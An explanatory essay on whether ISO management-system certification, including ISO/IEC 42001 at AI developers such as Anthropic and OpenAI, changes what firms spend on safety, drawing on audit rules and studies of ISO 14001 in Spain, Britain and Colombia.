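# Do management-system standards change what AI developers spend on safety?

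## What certification requires and how it could change spending

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages part of its work: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, how the organisation checks its own work and what it does when something goes wrong. The best-known ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, ISO 45001 health and safety at work, and ISO/IEC 27001 information security. In 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) added ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. A firm that follows one of these standards can pay an outside body to audit it and, if it meets the requirements, issue a certificate.

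A firm may hold a certificate without spending more on safety, and extra spending may not make anyone safer. Safety spending is the money, staff time or computing power that a firm uses to find, assess, reduce or monitor the harm its activities may cause. There appears to be no published estimate of how certification affects this spending at AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from fields with a longer history of certification, such as environmental management and workplace safety, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what an auditor checks.

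### The shared clauses

Since 2012, the committees that write these standards have had a common template. It was long known as Annex SL, after its place in ISO's drafting rules, but is in Annex Q of the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026). The vast majority of ISO's management-system standards follow it, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2021). The template supplies the clause numbers, titles, core definitions and much of the text. Each committee inserts its subject and adds its own requirements.

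ISO/IEC's *Annex SL* (2018) sets out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4, on context, requires the firm to determine which internal and external issues affect it, what interested parties require of it, and what its management system covers. Clause 5, on leadership, makes top management responsible for setting a policy and assigning roles. Under clause 6, on planning, the firm identifies risks, sets objectives and decides who will do what by when. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competent staff and documents. Under clause 8, on operation, the firm carries out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to evaluate its performance through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures, remove their causes and keep improving.

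Top management must ensure that the necessary resources are available (clause 5.1), and the firm must work out what resources it needs to meet each objective (6.2). Clause 7.1 requires it to "determine and provide the resources needed" to set up, run and improve the management system. None of these clauses sets an amount, a share of revenue or a minimum number of staff. The resources a firm needs depend on its objectives, which it writes itself. An AI developer that commits to testing each new model for two kinds of misuse can therefore conform with a smaller team than one that commits to testing for twenty. Clause 7.1 also covers only the resources that the management system needs, which may be considerably less than what is needed to address the hazard.

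An auditor who works only from the text that management-system standards share may find no written safety budget to inspect. According to draft guidance that ISO circulated for standards committees in 2023, the verb "determine" does not in itself oblige a firm to keep documents as evidence. The draft never became final, but iTeh Standards' *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* reproduces part of it. An individual standard can still add a duty to keep a written budget.

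Under ISO's rules, a management-system standard also must not include specifications, test methods or performance levels for the products or services of the firm that uses it (ISO/IEC, 2021). The rule does not mention budgets, but it excludes requirements that would indirectly force spending up, such as a minimum safety-test score for every model.

### From application to certificate

A company seeking certification first defines the scope of its management system, which may cover the whole company, one division or a list of functions. Auditors do not assess what lies outside the certificate's scope. The 2023 draft guidance distinguishes the scope of the system from the scope of its certification and recommends that a firm's statement of scope be factual and not mislead interested parties. If the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. The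 duty to make resources available can then fall on the head of a product group, who may have no say in how the company divides its money between research and safety.

The next steps are similar across certifiers. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, which offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, expects a firm to compare its practice with the standard, fill the gaps and request a quote. In stage 1, auditors judge whether the firm is ready by reviewing its documents, the scope and management's commitment, and they point out what is missing. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and conforms to the standard. Each requirement the firm fails to meet is a nonconformity, and the firm must correct its cause. A nonconformity is major if it puts the system's intended results in doubt, and minor otherwise. Auditors must verify that the firm has fixed any major nonconformities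 before it can be certified, but an acceptable plan is enough for minor ones. After certification, auditors return for surveillance visits, typically every year, and the firm must renew its certificate every three years.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, requires them to determine how long each client's audit should last (European Accreditation, 2018). NSAI starts from the number of employees who work on any stage of an AI system's life, then adjusts for factors such as complexity, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. However, a questioner complained to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, that certifiers often leave out the hours auditors need to prepare, so auditors have to prepare in their personal time.

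Management-system certification is a third-party activity because an independent body carries it out, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. An internal audit is first-party, and a customer's audit of a supplier is second-party. The independent body is nevertheless paid by the firm it audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats that income as a potential threat to impartiality, and ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, singles out certifiers with few clients or one dominant client. Researchers have tested experimentally, with pollution auditors, what happens when someone other than the audited firm pays.

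To protect its impartiality, a certification body may not sell management-system consultancy, whether or not it is accredited. If a related body has advised a client, a recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client, according to European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*. The rule is awkward to apply in one country described on the same page, where several certifiers use freelance auditors, most of whom also work as consultants.

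An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial under ISO/IEC 17021-1. It does not repeat the certifier's audits of individual firms. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, the standard also covers certification decisions, surveillance, appeals and complaints. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer who relies on a certificate has to check who issued it.

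### How a certificate could move a budget

The most obvious effect is the cost of the certificate. *Does ISO14001 raise firms' awareness of environmental protection?* (Ni, Tamechika and colleagues, 2016) cites an initial cost of $24,000 to $128,000 for ISO 14001, depending on the size of the firm, plus training and auditing fees. The estimate dates from 2003 and concerns a different standard, so it gives only an order of magnitude. A small manufacturer would notice such a sum, but it would hardly pay one senior engineer for a year at a large AI company. In both cases it shows up as additional spending before anyone has reduced a hazard.

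Advocates of certification have most reason to hope that it will raise safety spending through repairs. Suppose a company's procedures require a risk assessment before each release, and the auditors discover that two product teams skip it. If the company hires people to do the missing assessments, both safety spending and the amount of safety work rise. The increase depends on how far the company was from meeting the standard, and a company that already met it has nothing to repair. But companies set many of the requirements themselves, so this one can sometimes close the gap more cheaply by rewriting the procedure to match what the two teams already do.

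Reported safety spending can also rise without any new money. A company that has to describe its safety function to an auditor may decide that engineers who have tested models for reliability for years count as safety staff. Its safety share (safety spending divided by a stated total, such as revenue or research compute) then rises, though everyone does the same job as before. Such relabelling need not be dishonest, and the old figure may have been too low, but anyone comparing the two years could mistake the change for new spending.

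Documentation can also take time away from substantive safety work, because the people who write risk registers, prepare for audits and answer auditors' questions are often the people who would otherwise run tests. Total spending then stays flat while substantive work shrinks. In the extreme case, which organisational researchers call decoupling, a firm holds the certificate and keeps its documents in order, but its daily practice barely changes. Surveillance visits should catch some of this, but they are short and the firm knows roughly when to expect them.

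Certification might also lower safety spending without reducing protection. Supporters of ISO 14001 claim that it reduces the cost of waste, energy and materials, because a firm that maps its processes finds where it is using more than it needs. A software company that mapped its processes might find two teams running nearly identical safety tests and merge them.

Spending is therefore a poor measure of safety. A company may spend more because its products have become more dangerous, because it is responding to an accident, or because it buys expensive tests that find nothing. It may spend less because it has automated a good test. Neither effectiveness nor efficiency refers to the size of the budget. The template defines effectiveness as the extent to which a firm carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and the 2023 draft guidance warns committees not to confuse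 this with efficiency, which compares results with the resources used.

### Separating cause from selection

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and the ones that do are unlikely to be typical. Any difference between certified and uncertified firms that existed before certification is a selection effect, while the change that certification causes is a treatment effect. A comparison made at one date mixes the two. An invented example can show by how much, using two groups of AI companies, one of which gains certificates between the first year and the third.

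| Average safety spending | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that gain a certificate | $9.0m | $10.0m | +$1.0m |
| Companies that never do | $4.8m | $5.0m | +$0.2m |

In year 3 the certified companies spend twice as much as the others, a gap of $5.0 million, but $4.2 million of that gap already existed in year 1, before any company was certified. Between those years, spending rose by $1.0 million at the certified companies and by $0.2 million at the uncertified ones, which faced the same market and the same news. The difference between the two increases is $0.8 million, or 16% of the year 3 gap.

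This calculation is a difference-in-differences. It uses the uncertified firms to estimate what the certified firms would have spent without a certificate, so it is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend. If their spending would have grown by the same percentage rather than the same dollar amount, the certified firms would have reached about $9.4 million without a certificate, and the effect shrinks to $0.6 million. A worse problem arises if a company appoints a new head of safety who both applies for the certificate and doubles the testing team. Its spending would have risen faster than the others' even without the certificate, but the method would attribute that extra spending to the certificate.

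The $0.8 million is not all safety work either. Suppose the accounts show that $0.2 million went on fees, consultants and staff to maintain the documents, and $0.3 million went on the pay of existing engineers whom the company now counts as safety staff. The remaining $0.3 million, spent on new testing and repairs, is 6% of the gap announced in the press release.

Economists have other ways to deal with selection. In a study of manufacturers in Vietnam, Ni and colleagues first model which firms adopt ISO 14001, then estimate the effect of adoption while correcting for selection. This method works best when some factor affects adoption but does not directly affect the outcome. For such factors, they use each firm's reports of its own conduct, including whether the firm follows environmental regulations. But following regulations may well affect how much waste a firm discharges, whether or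 not it adopts the standard.

### Profits before and after ISO 14001 in the Basque Country

Spanish data clearly show this kind of selection. In *Cause and Effect?*, Dick, Heras and Molina-Azorín (2008) compared 268 Basque Country firms that had an ISO 14001 certificate with 7,232 that did not, from 2000 to 2005. The study measured financial performance, so it is not evidence about safety budgets. It is useful here because its financial data cover the years before certification as well as after, and come from a commercial database rather than from managers' opinions of their own project.

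Certified firms were more profitable and grew faster than uncertified ones, but this advantage came before the certificate. Certified firms earned an average return on assets (profit before interest and tax, divided by total assets) of 5.9%, against 4.3% for uncertified firms. The researchers then separated out the observations from firms that did not yet have a certificate but would gain one by the end of 2005. These future holders earned about 6.2%, compared with 5.6% for firms that already had the certificate and 4.3% for the rest. Cumulative sales growth followed the same order, at 61% for future holders, 44% for current holders and 37% for the rest.

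The working paper also compared profitability before and after certification. Certified firms were on average 124.5% more profitable than uncertified firms in the years before certification and 26.6% more profitable in the years after. Firms may apply after unusually good years, in which case their profits would tend to fall back towards the average regardless of the audit. The decline therefore does not show that certification hurt profits, and it could hide a modest benefit.

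The published version, by Heras-Saizarbitoria, Molina-Azorín and Dick (2011), in *ISO 14001 certification and financial performance*, adds a stricter test. Of 115 firms that gained the certificate between 2001 and 2005, 98 could be paired with an uncertified firm in the same sector and of similar size, with about 120 employees on average in both groups. Five years of accounts for each firm gave 980 observations, to which the researchers fitted this equation:

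$$ROA = b_0 + b_1\,Cert + b_2\,y + b_3\,(y \times Cert) + b_4\ln(sales) + error$$

*Cert* marks certification and *y* counts the years since the certification date. The coefficient *b*₁ is the gap in profitability at certification, which the researchers interpret as selection. It was 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points and statistically significant. The coefficient *b*₃ is any further gain or loss per year afterwards, which they interpret as treatment. It was a loss of 0.3 points per year, which could easily be due to chance.

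Selection may not explain the whole gap, because *b*₁ would also include any jump in profits in the year of certification. One of the paper's checks finds such a jump, of about 4 points in the year of adoption, followed by a negative effect of about 2 points the year after. Another check, which looks at changes within firms, finds no significant effect. Together with the higher profits of firms still waiting for their certificates, these results make selection the better explanation for most of the gap, though there may also be a brief effect around the audit.

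Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also infer that savings from certification must on average have covered its cost, since profits did not fall. This inference is weaker, because the cost of a certificate is small compared with the ordinary swings in a firm's profits and could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

They explain the selection by saying that profitable firms have spare money for things they do not strictly need, and that a certificate lets them advertise this. If that money also pays for safety staff, certified firms will have larger safety budgets even where the certificate has changed nothing. Certification can still have a real effect alongside selection, and the answer can depend on what one measures. Dick and colleagues report that in Michael Toffel's 2006 study of toxic emissions in the United States, the companies that sought ISO 14001 were cleaner to begin with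 and improved further relative to the rest after certification.

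## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a study like that of the Basque researchers, who had six years of accounts for thousands of firms. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, and the AI companies that gained certificates early are still in their first three-year cycle. The text of the standard and the companies' statements about their certificates give some idea of where extra spending could come from and how hard it would be to detect.

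### What the standard adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the shared template, and most of its additions to the main clauses concern AI risk assessment, AI risk treatment and AI system impact assessment. In the final draft, which NIST, the US standards institute, mapped against its own framework for managing AI risk, each of these tasks appears in both clause 6, on planning, and clause 8, on operation. A company therefore has to carry out the assessments as well as design them.

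Top management sets an AI policy that governs all of this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts three further controls on the policy, under which the company writes it down, aligns it with its other policies and reviews it on a schedule.

The risk assessment starts from the company's own objectives, while the impact assessment starts from the people its systems affect. If a company sells a chatbot for medical questions, its risk assessment might list lawsuits and the loss of a hospital contract, but its impact assessment would have to consider a patient who puts off seeing a doctor because the chatbot was reassuring. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, companies must assess effects on individuals, groups and society, and document the results. The compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions explains that these results then inform the risk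 assessment. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon could treat this as a societal impact, but it would choose the test and the acceptable result itself.

Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks a company has identified. The controls cover nine areas, which the vendor RiskProfs lists as policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relations with third parties. The controls on system development include verifying the design, planning deployment, monitoring the system once it is running, and keeping event logs.

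A company need not adopt all 38 controls. It compares the controls it considers necessary with the full list and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion in a statement of applicability. A firm that only uses AI bought from others might exclude some controls on development. This freedom is limited because most controls apply to most organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and auditors rely heavily on the statement when they examine a company's controls.

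Interpreting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires the company's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company applies and those it excludes. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, applies only "as defined by the scope" and cites version 1.2 of the company's statement. Two companies can hold certificates with the same wording even if one has excluded controls that the other applies.

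### What the resource controls require

Five of the 38 controls concern resources, the closest the standard comes to safety spending. One covers resource documentation in general, and the other four cover data, tools, computing and people. ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.4* describes a documentation duty, under which a company identifies what its AI systems depend on and keeps the record up to date. The record of people includes their roles and competence.

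An AI developer could satisfy these controls with an inventory of its training data, its testing software, its computing clusters and the teams that work on each model. An inventory that listed 10,000 chips for training and 20 for safety tests would still comply. The auditor could object only if 20 chips were too few to meet a testing objective that the company had set itself.

The controls may be more useful for measurement. A company that keeps a good inventory of computing and staff at each stage of a model's life has much of the data needed to calculate the share that goes to safety, though it would still have to decide which entries count as safety. Only the company and its auditors see the inventory, and a certificate does not disclose it.

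### Rules for the certifiers

For the first year and a half, certifiers followed ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, because there were no requirements specific to auditing AI management systems. ISO (2025) added these in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general standard.

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) sets out the general and specific technical knowledge that auditors and other staff must have, and links these criteria to the newness of the market. An auditor with twenty years in information security can check that an access log exists, but may not know whether a company's tests of a language model make sense.

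ISO/IEC 42006 also has provisions on conflicts of interest and the scope of certification. ISO's contents list shows a mandatory annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of example calculations. Certifiers compete for clients, so if each can set its own hours, the cheapest offer may come from the one that plans to spend the least time auditing. A common method should make that harder. Another annex contains an optional template for the certificate.

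None of this turns the audit into a test of a model, though better auditors may find more that a company has to repair.

Accreditation was also slow to arrive. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first body that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited its first, BSI, only in January 2026. Joe Sigman, a manager at Schellman, recalls in *ISO 42001* (2025) that one organisation claimed to be the first with a certificate before the final draft of the standard was out. Schellman sells accredited audits and so has an interest in distinguishing accredited certificates from unaccredited ones, but the timing alone makes such a claim weak.

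### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to do so. The company presented the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement came six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the first audit took place under the general rules for certifiers.

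The certificate's scope is less clear. Anthropic did not state it in the announcement, which directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. On a help page about certifications, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, which other companies use to build on its models. It refers users of the consumer versions of Claude to a different page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either. The entry is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after the announcement, so its date does not show when the certificate began.

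It is unclear from these public descriptions whether Schellman's auditors looked at training, dangerous-capability evaluations or internal use, all of which matter a great deal for safety at a frontier developer. A company makes its largest decisions about computing power in training. Dangerous-capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Companies often use a model internally before any customer has access to it. A management system built around commercial products could leave out much of this work and still have a valid certificate.

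Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices, offers partial evidence. The July 2026 version lists nine ways in which Anthropic assesses risk. The last is external certification, which the compliance team handles. Regular evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are listed separately. For catastrophic risks, the company refers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with legal requirements.

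The list does not rule out a connection between the certificate and dangerous-capability work. A company can bring an existing safety policy into its management system, and Anthropic described the certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic did bring that policy in, auditors may have checked whether staff followed it. The scope statement and the statement of applicability would mostly settle whether the certificate covers this work.

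Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone look up a client and check whether its certificate is valid, which protects buyers against expired or invented certificates. Under its published policy, Schellman suspends clients that stop meeting the conditions for certification, and a suspended certificate is invalid.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and other holders

OpenAI describes a broader scope. According to its *Security & privacy*, OpenAI's AI management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its roles as producer and provider of AI. Its information security and privacy certificates cover only a short list of business services. The words "models" and "producer" suggest that the AI management system includes at least some development work, but they do not establish that it includes training runs or dangerous-capability evaluations.

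The page shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but doesn't give the certifier or the date. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* mentions four ISO standards, all for security or privacy. The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps because the table covers security and privacy controls. The best evidence for the date is StackPosture's *OpenAI*, from an anonymous tracking site, which recorded the certification on the company's portal on 10 June 2026. This evidence is weak, and OpenAI may already have had the certificate for some time.

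Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM as certificate holders. She says AWS, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations. She mentions Google Cloud, which sells computing services, but not Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. She also does not name Meta or xAI, but she does not claim that her list is complete.

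Where the holders give details, the certificates are scoped by product. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM obtained one for the management system of its Granite language models. Salesforce's certificate covers its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI, according to the company's *ISO 42001:2023*. In March 2026, Oracle announced a certificate for its whole portfolio of AI services in Menhinick and Faini's *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*.

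Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure is thus buying from a certified service. A reader who sees Microsoft in a list of certificates could misunderstand what this means, because the certificate concerns Microsoft's management of the service and gives no assurance about how OpenAI trained or tested the model before Microsoft received it.

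Limiting a certificate's scope to products makes commercial sense, because customers are a large part of the reason to get certified. Bologa describes the certificate as something to show nervous corporate customers, and Sigman reports that Microsoft requires it of suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. A company that wants such contracts needs a certificate for what it sells. Including unreleased models would lengthen the audit and might not win any more customers.

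### The cost of a certificate

According to Sigman, stage 1 of an audit typically takes one or two days and stage 2 takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. If three auditors each worked the maximum of 17 working days, at an assumed rate of $3,000 per auditor per day, the first audit would cost about $153,000, a little above the old range for ISO 14001.

The company's own staff would cost more. If ten people each spend half a year on preparation, and each costs the company $500,000 a year, that adds $2.5 million and brings the first-year total to about $2.7 million. The day rate, team sizes and pay are assumptions, and the true total could be much lower. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and Sigman points out that a company with a certified security system can reuse its arrangements for risk assessment, internal audit and incident response.

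The $2.7 million is about 0.004% of the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic has since announced. If the company spent a tenth of that round in a year, the certificate would account for about 0.04% of the year's spending. Bologa expects some small vendors, however, to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors.

A visible change in spending at a frontier developer would therefore have to come from fixes that the audit prompts, such as hiring evaluators or giving them more computing power.

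### Why the effect is hard to estimate

Even such a change would be hard to attribute to the certificate, partly because there are so few companies to compare. Suppose five frontier developers had usable accounts, and two of them were certified. The clearest possible result would be that the certified pair had the two largest increases in safety spending. But there are ten possible pairs among five companies, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want a probability of one in twenty or lower. More certificates will not necessarily help, because once every developer has one, there is no uncertified group left for comparison.

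The comparison also needs spending figures from before certification. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published yearly safety spending figures that use one definition and run from before its certificate to after it. For Anthropic, a 2024 baseline might be too late. The company announced its certificate in the second week of 2025, so it must have done much of the preparation in 2024, and that year's figures would include any hiring for the audit. A clean baseline would have to come from 2023, before the standard existed.

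When a certificate covers only some of a company's products, its effect on safety spending is also harder to detect. If certification raised safety spending by 20% in the division that sells to businesses, and that division accounted for a tenth of the company's safety spending, the company-wide figure would rise by 2%. At a fast-growing company, nobody could distinguish that from ordinary growth. An analyst would need separate accounts for the certified division, which a company has little reason to publish.

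Anthropic made other changes at about the same time, each of which could have changed its safety budget. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before ISO and the IEC published the standard, and revised it shortly before announcing its certificate. It added the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and revised the scaling policy again in February 2026. Anthropic also had a public safety policy before it could apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, much as the firms in the Basque data that sought certificates were already doing better. A large safety budget at Anthropic today would therefore be weak evidence of the certificate's effect.

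Microsoft's suppliers may offer a better test. If Microsoft requires certification only above a certain level of risk, researchers could compare suppliers just above that level with suppliers just below it, before and after the requirement took effect. The suppliers above it would have sought certificates because a customer insisted, which removes much of the selection effect. The study would need spending records from both groups. Its result would apply to firms that sell software and services to Microsoft, and would be a less certain guide to companies that train frontier models.

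## ISO 14001 and spending on environmental protection

No government appears to survey AI developers about their spending on safety, but several ask manufacturers what they spend on environmental protection. In Britain, Spain, Colombia and Vietnam, the same surveys also recorded how firms managed environmental protection, so ISO 14001 is the standard for which researchers can most directly compare spending with certification.

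*Corporate Environmental R&D*, by Del Río, García-Quevedo and Martínez-Ros, counts only six papers on what leads firms to spend on environmental research and development (R&D). *End-of-pipe and cleaner production technologies*, by Garcia-Quevedo, Martinez-Ros and Tchorzewska (2021), points out that surveys usually ask whether a firm has invested in a green technology, but not how much it invested.

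### What the surveys count

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (DEFRA) sent its expenditure survey to a random sample of manufacturing, mining and quarrying companies with at least ten employees. The sample included industries with different potential to pollute. *The Impact of Regulatory Complexity upon Self-regulation* (Demirel, Iatridis and Kesidou, 2018) describes a round in which DEFRA contacted 7,827 facilities and 2,352 (30%) returned valid answers.

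In this survey, DEFRA asked each firm whether it had no environmental management system, an in-house one, one certified to ISO 14001, or one certified to EMAS, the European Union's scheme. Researchers can therefore compare certified firms with firms that run a similar system without a certificate, which gives a better estimate of what the outside audit adds. Of the 2,076 firms that Demirel and colleagues analysed, 35% had a system, so the comparison covers roughly 730 firms, about half of them certified. It is hard to repeat with later data because in the following two years DEFRA surveyed only heavy polluters and received about 200 responses each time.

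Demirel and Kesidou (2011), in *Stimulating different types of eco-innovation in the UK*, used an earlier round of the survey and studied three kinds of spending. End-of-pipe equipment, such as a scrubber that removes sulphur from a coal plant's exhaust, captures pollution after the plant has produced it. Cleaner production changes the process so that it creates less pollution, for example by using less water or reusing waste gas. Environmental R&D is the search for better methods. AI developers face a similar choice among filters that block dangerous answers, changes to how they train the model, and research.

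Cleaner production equipment, such as a furnace that burns less fuel, cuts emissions and saves money, so it is hard to say how much of its price counts as environmental spending. Someone in the firm has to decide how much to report. Demirel and Kesidou found that firms invested in both end-of-pipe equipment and cleaner production mainly because they were upgrading machinery to become more efficient. Some of the spending in the survey may therefore be ordinary investment that happened to reduce pollution.

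A management system could also raise reported spending even if actual spending stays the same, because a firm that keeps a register of its environmental projects will probably find more to report.

### Certified and uncertified systems in Britain

Many firms in expenditure surveys report no spending of a given kind. In the Spanish data of Garcia-Quevedo and colleagues, 30% of firms invested in cleaner production and 23% in end-of-pipe equipment between 2008 and 2014. An ordinary linear regression on all the firms can predict negative spending for some of them and tends to misjudge the effect of a certificate. Leaving out the zeros is no better, because it removes the firms that decided not to spend.

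Demirel and Kesidou used a Tobit model, which economists designed for data of this kind. It assumes that each firm *i* has an underlying inclination to spend, *y\**, which can fall below zero. The survey shows the amount only when the inclination is positive, and otherwise shows a zero:

$$y_i^* = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad y_i = \max(0,\; y_i^*)$$

Here *x* stands for the firm's characteristics, such as the regulation it faces and its management system, *β* for their effects, and *ε* for everything else, which the model assumes to be normally distributed. The model estimates *β* from all the firms, using the probability that the inclination was zero or less for those that report no spending and the likelihood of the reported amount for the rest.

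The coefficient measures the change in a firm's inclination to spend, so it overstates the change in actual spending. The average change in spending is roughly the coefficient multiplied by the probability that the firm spends anything. If the coefficient for certification were £10,000 and a firm had a 30% chance of spending anything, its expected spending would rise by about £3,000.

Demirel and Kesidou found that environmental management systems were associated with higher spending on end-of-pipe equipment and environmental R&D, and that ISO 14001 certification strengthened both relationships. They report no such strengthening for cleaner production. Corporate social responsibility policies, which a firm can adopt without an audit, had no significant effect on any of the three types of spending. Environmental regulation also raised spending on end-of-pipe equipment and R&D.

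This is the most favourable evidence for certification among the spending studies. An effect on end-of-pipe spending would also be the most impressive kind, because equipment such as a scrubber usually costs money without earning any. But the result comes from comparing different firms, so selection may explain part of it.

Another weakness of the Tobit model is that it uses the same coefficient for whether a firm spends and how much it spends. If certificates led some firms to buy a first, cheap filter but had no effect on firms that already spent heavily, the estimate could look like a general increase in spending.

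The same two economists, Kesidou and Demirel, later studied 1,566 firms that answered the 2006 survey. *On the drivers of eco-innovations* (2012) uses a Heckman selection model to separate the two decisions, with one equation for whether a firm spends and another for how much. The second equation includes a correction because the firms that chose to spend are not a random sample of all firms.

Kesidou and Demirel found that pressure from customers and society affected whether firms invested in eco-innovation (changes that reduce environmental harm), but not how much. They conclude that firms start investing to meet the minimum that customers and society expect. The amount invested rose with cost savings, stricter regulation and organisational capabilities. Garcia-Quevedo and colleagues count management systems and certificates among such capabilities, but the term is broad, so the result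 is only indirect evidence that ISO 14001 increases spending.

If customers' demands for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates work in the same way, certification might lead a small vendor to hire its first safety engineer but have little effect on the safety budget of a frontier developer that already employs many.

The 2018 study by Demirel and colleagues gives more reason for caution. They treated certification as the second of two decisions, because a firm first sets up a system, runs it for a trial period and fixes the gaps, and only then decides whether to bring in an outside auditor. Their model estimates which firms have a system and which of those have it certified, and it allows for unmeasured factors that influence both decisions.

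Firms with larger budgets for environmental R&D were more likely to have an environmental management system, but among firms with a system, budget size was not significantly related to certification. The same was true of cost savings and of investment in equipment upgrades. If certification substantially raised R&D spending, certified firms should have larger R&D budgets than comparable firms with an uncertified system.

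This result weakens the case that certification adds much to R&D spending, but it does not refute the 2011 finding. Demirel and colleagues included only firms that had some environmental spending, used a later round of the survey, and controlled for several other measures of environmental effort. Their model treats the R&D budget as a possible cause of certification, so it was not designed to estimate the effect of certification on the budget. The British evidence is stronger for a link between spending and having a management system than for a link between spending and having that system certified.

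The study also found unexpected differences between certified firms and others. Firms that said national regulation had affected their environmental investments were more likely to have a management system but less likely to have it certified. The most energy-intensive industries were more likely to set up systems, while certification was more common in a group of industries that used less energy. Demirel and colleagues suggest that outsiders learn little from a certificate where authorities already measure pollution closely, and that firms use it to show they are responsible where the rules are looser.

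Firms fix many of the gaps during the trial period, so the year before certification is a poor baseline for environmental spending too.

### Spanish firms over several years

Researchers can control for some differences between firms by following the same firms over time. Garcia-Quevedo and colleagues did this with 2,562 Spanish manufacturers in 30 sectors. Spain's statistics office surveyed the firms each year about their environmental spending and telephoned those whose answers were unclear. Each firm appears in the data for at least four of the seven years from 2008 to 2014.

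Repeated observations let the researchers control for whatever stays the same about a firm, such as an owner who has always cared about pollution, but not for something that changes at the same time as the management system.

Garcia-Quevedo and colleagues found that introducing an environmental management system was associated particularly with investment in cleaner production that reduced energy use. Such investment lowers operating costs in the long run, whereas end-of-pipe equipment brings the firm little except lower emissions. The result therefore fits the claim that a management system helps a firm find savings better than it fits the hope that a system makes firms pay for protection that benefits only other people.

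This differs from the 2011 British result, where certification was associated with end-of-pipe equipment and R&D. The research questions were slightly different, since the Spanish finding is about introducing a system and the British one is about what a certificate adds to it. The countries and years also differ. The Spanish study is better designed to account for permanent differences between firms, but the British survey makes it possible to separate the certificate from the system. Neither study reliably estimates the effect of certification on a firm's total environmental budget.

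According to Garcia-Quevedo and colleagues, policy instruments drove green investment by Spanish firms more than the firms' own organisational capabilities did. Firms that received subsidies or tax credits invested more, though only 3% of firms reported a subsidy. Firms with staff who worked on environmental protection also invested more. Environmental taxes seemed to have no effect, but the researchers recorded only whether a firm paid them, so they could not tell whether a high tax worked better than a low one.

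Another Spanish panel covers only R&D. Del Río and colleagues used a national innovation survey for 2008 to 2016 to study how organisational changes affect a firm's spending on environmental R&D. They distinguished new work procedures, new ways of dividing responsibilities and decisions among employees, and new relations with outside bodies. Firms that made organisational changes spent more on environmental R&D, and the link was clearest for changes in how they divided responsibilities and decisions.

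The study did not test ISO 14001, but a management-system standard requires a firm both to write procedures and to assign responsibilities. If the Spanish pattern also holds for AI developers, a developer that gave its safety team the power to delay a release might change its spending more than one that only documented its existing release process.

### The Colombian comparison

The largest differences in spending come from Colombia, where ONAC, the national accreditation body, used the government's environmental survey of industry for 2021 to compare 410 manufacturing establishments that had an ISO 14001 certificate with 2,137 that had not applied for one. Certified establishments accounted for 61% of spending on air and climate protection in the Pacific region and 53% in the Caribbean. ONAC concludes that the standard has a positive effect and recommends that the authorities promote it,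 possibly with subsidies or tax incentives.

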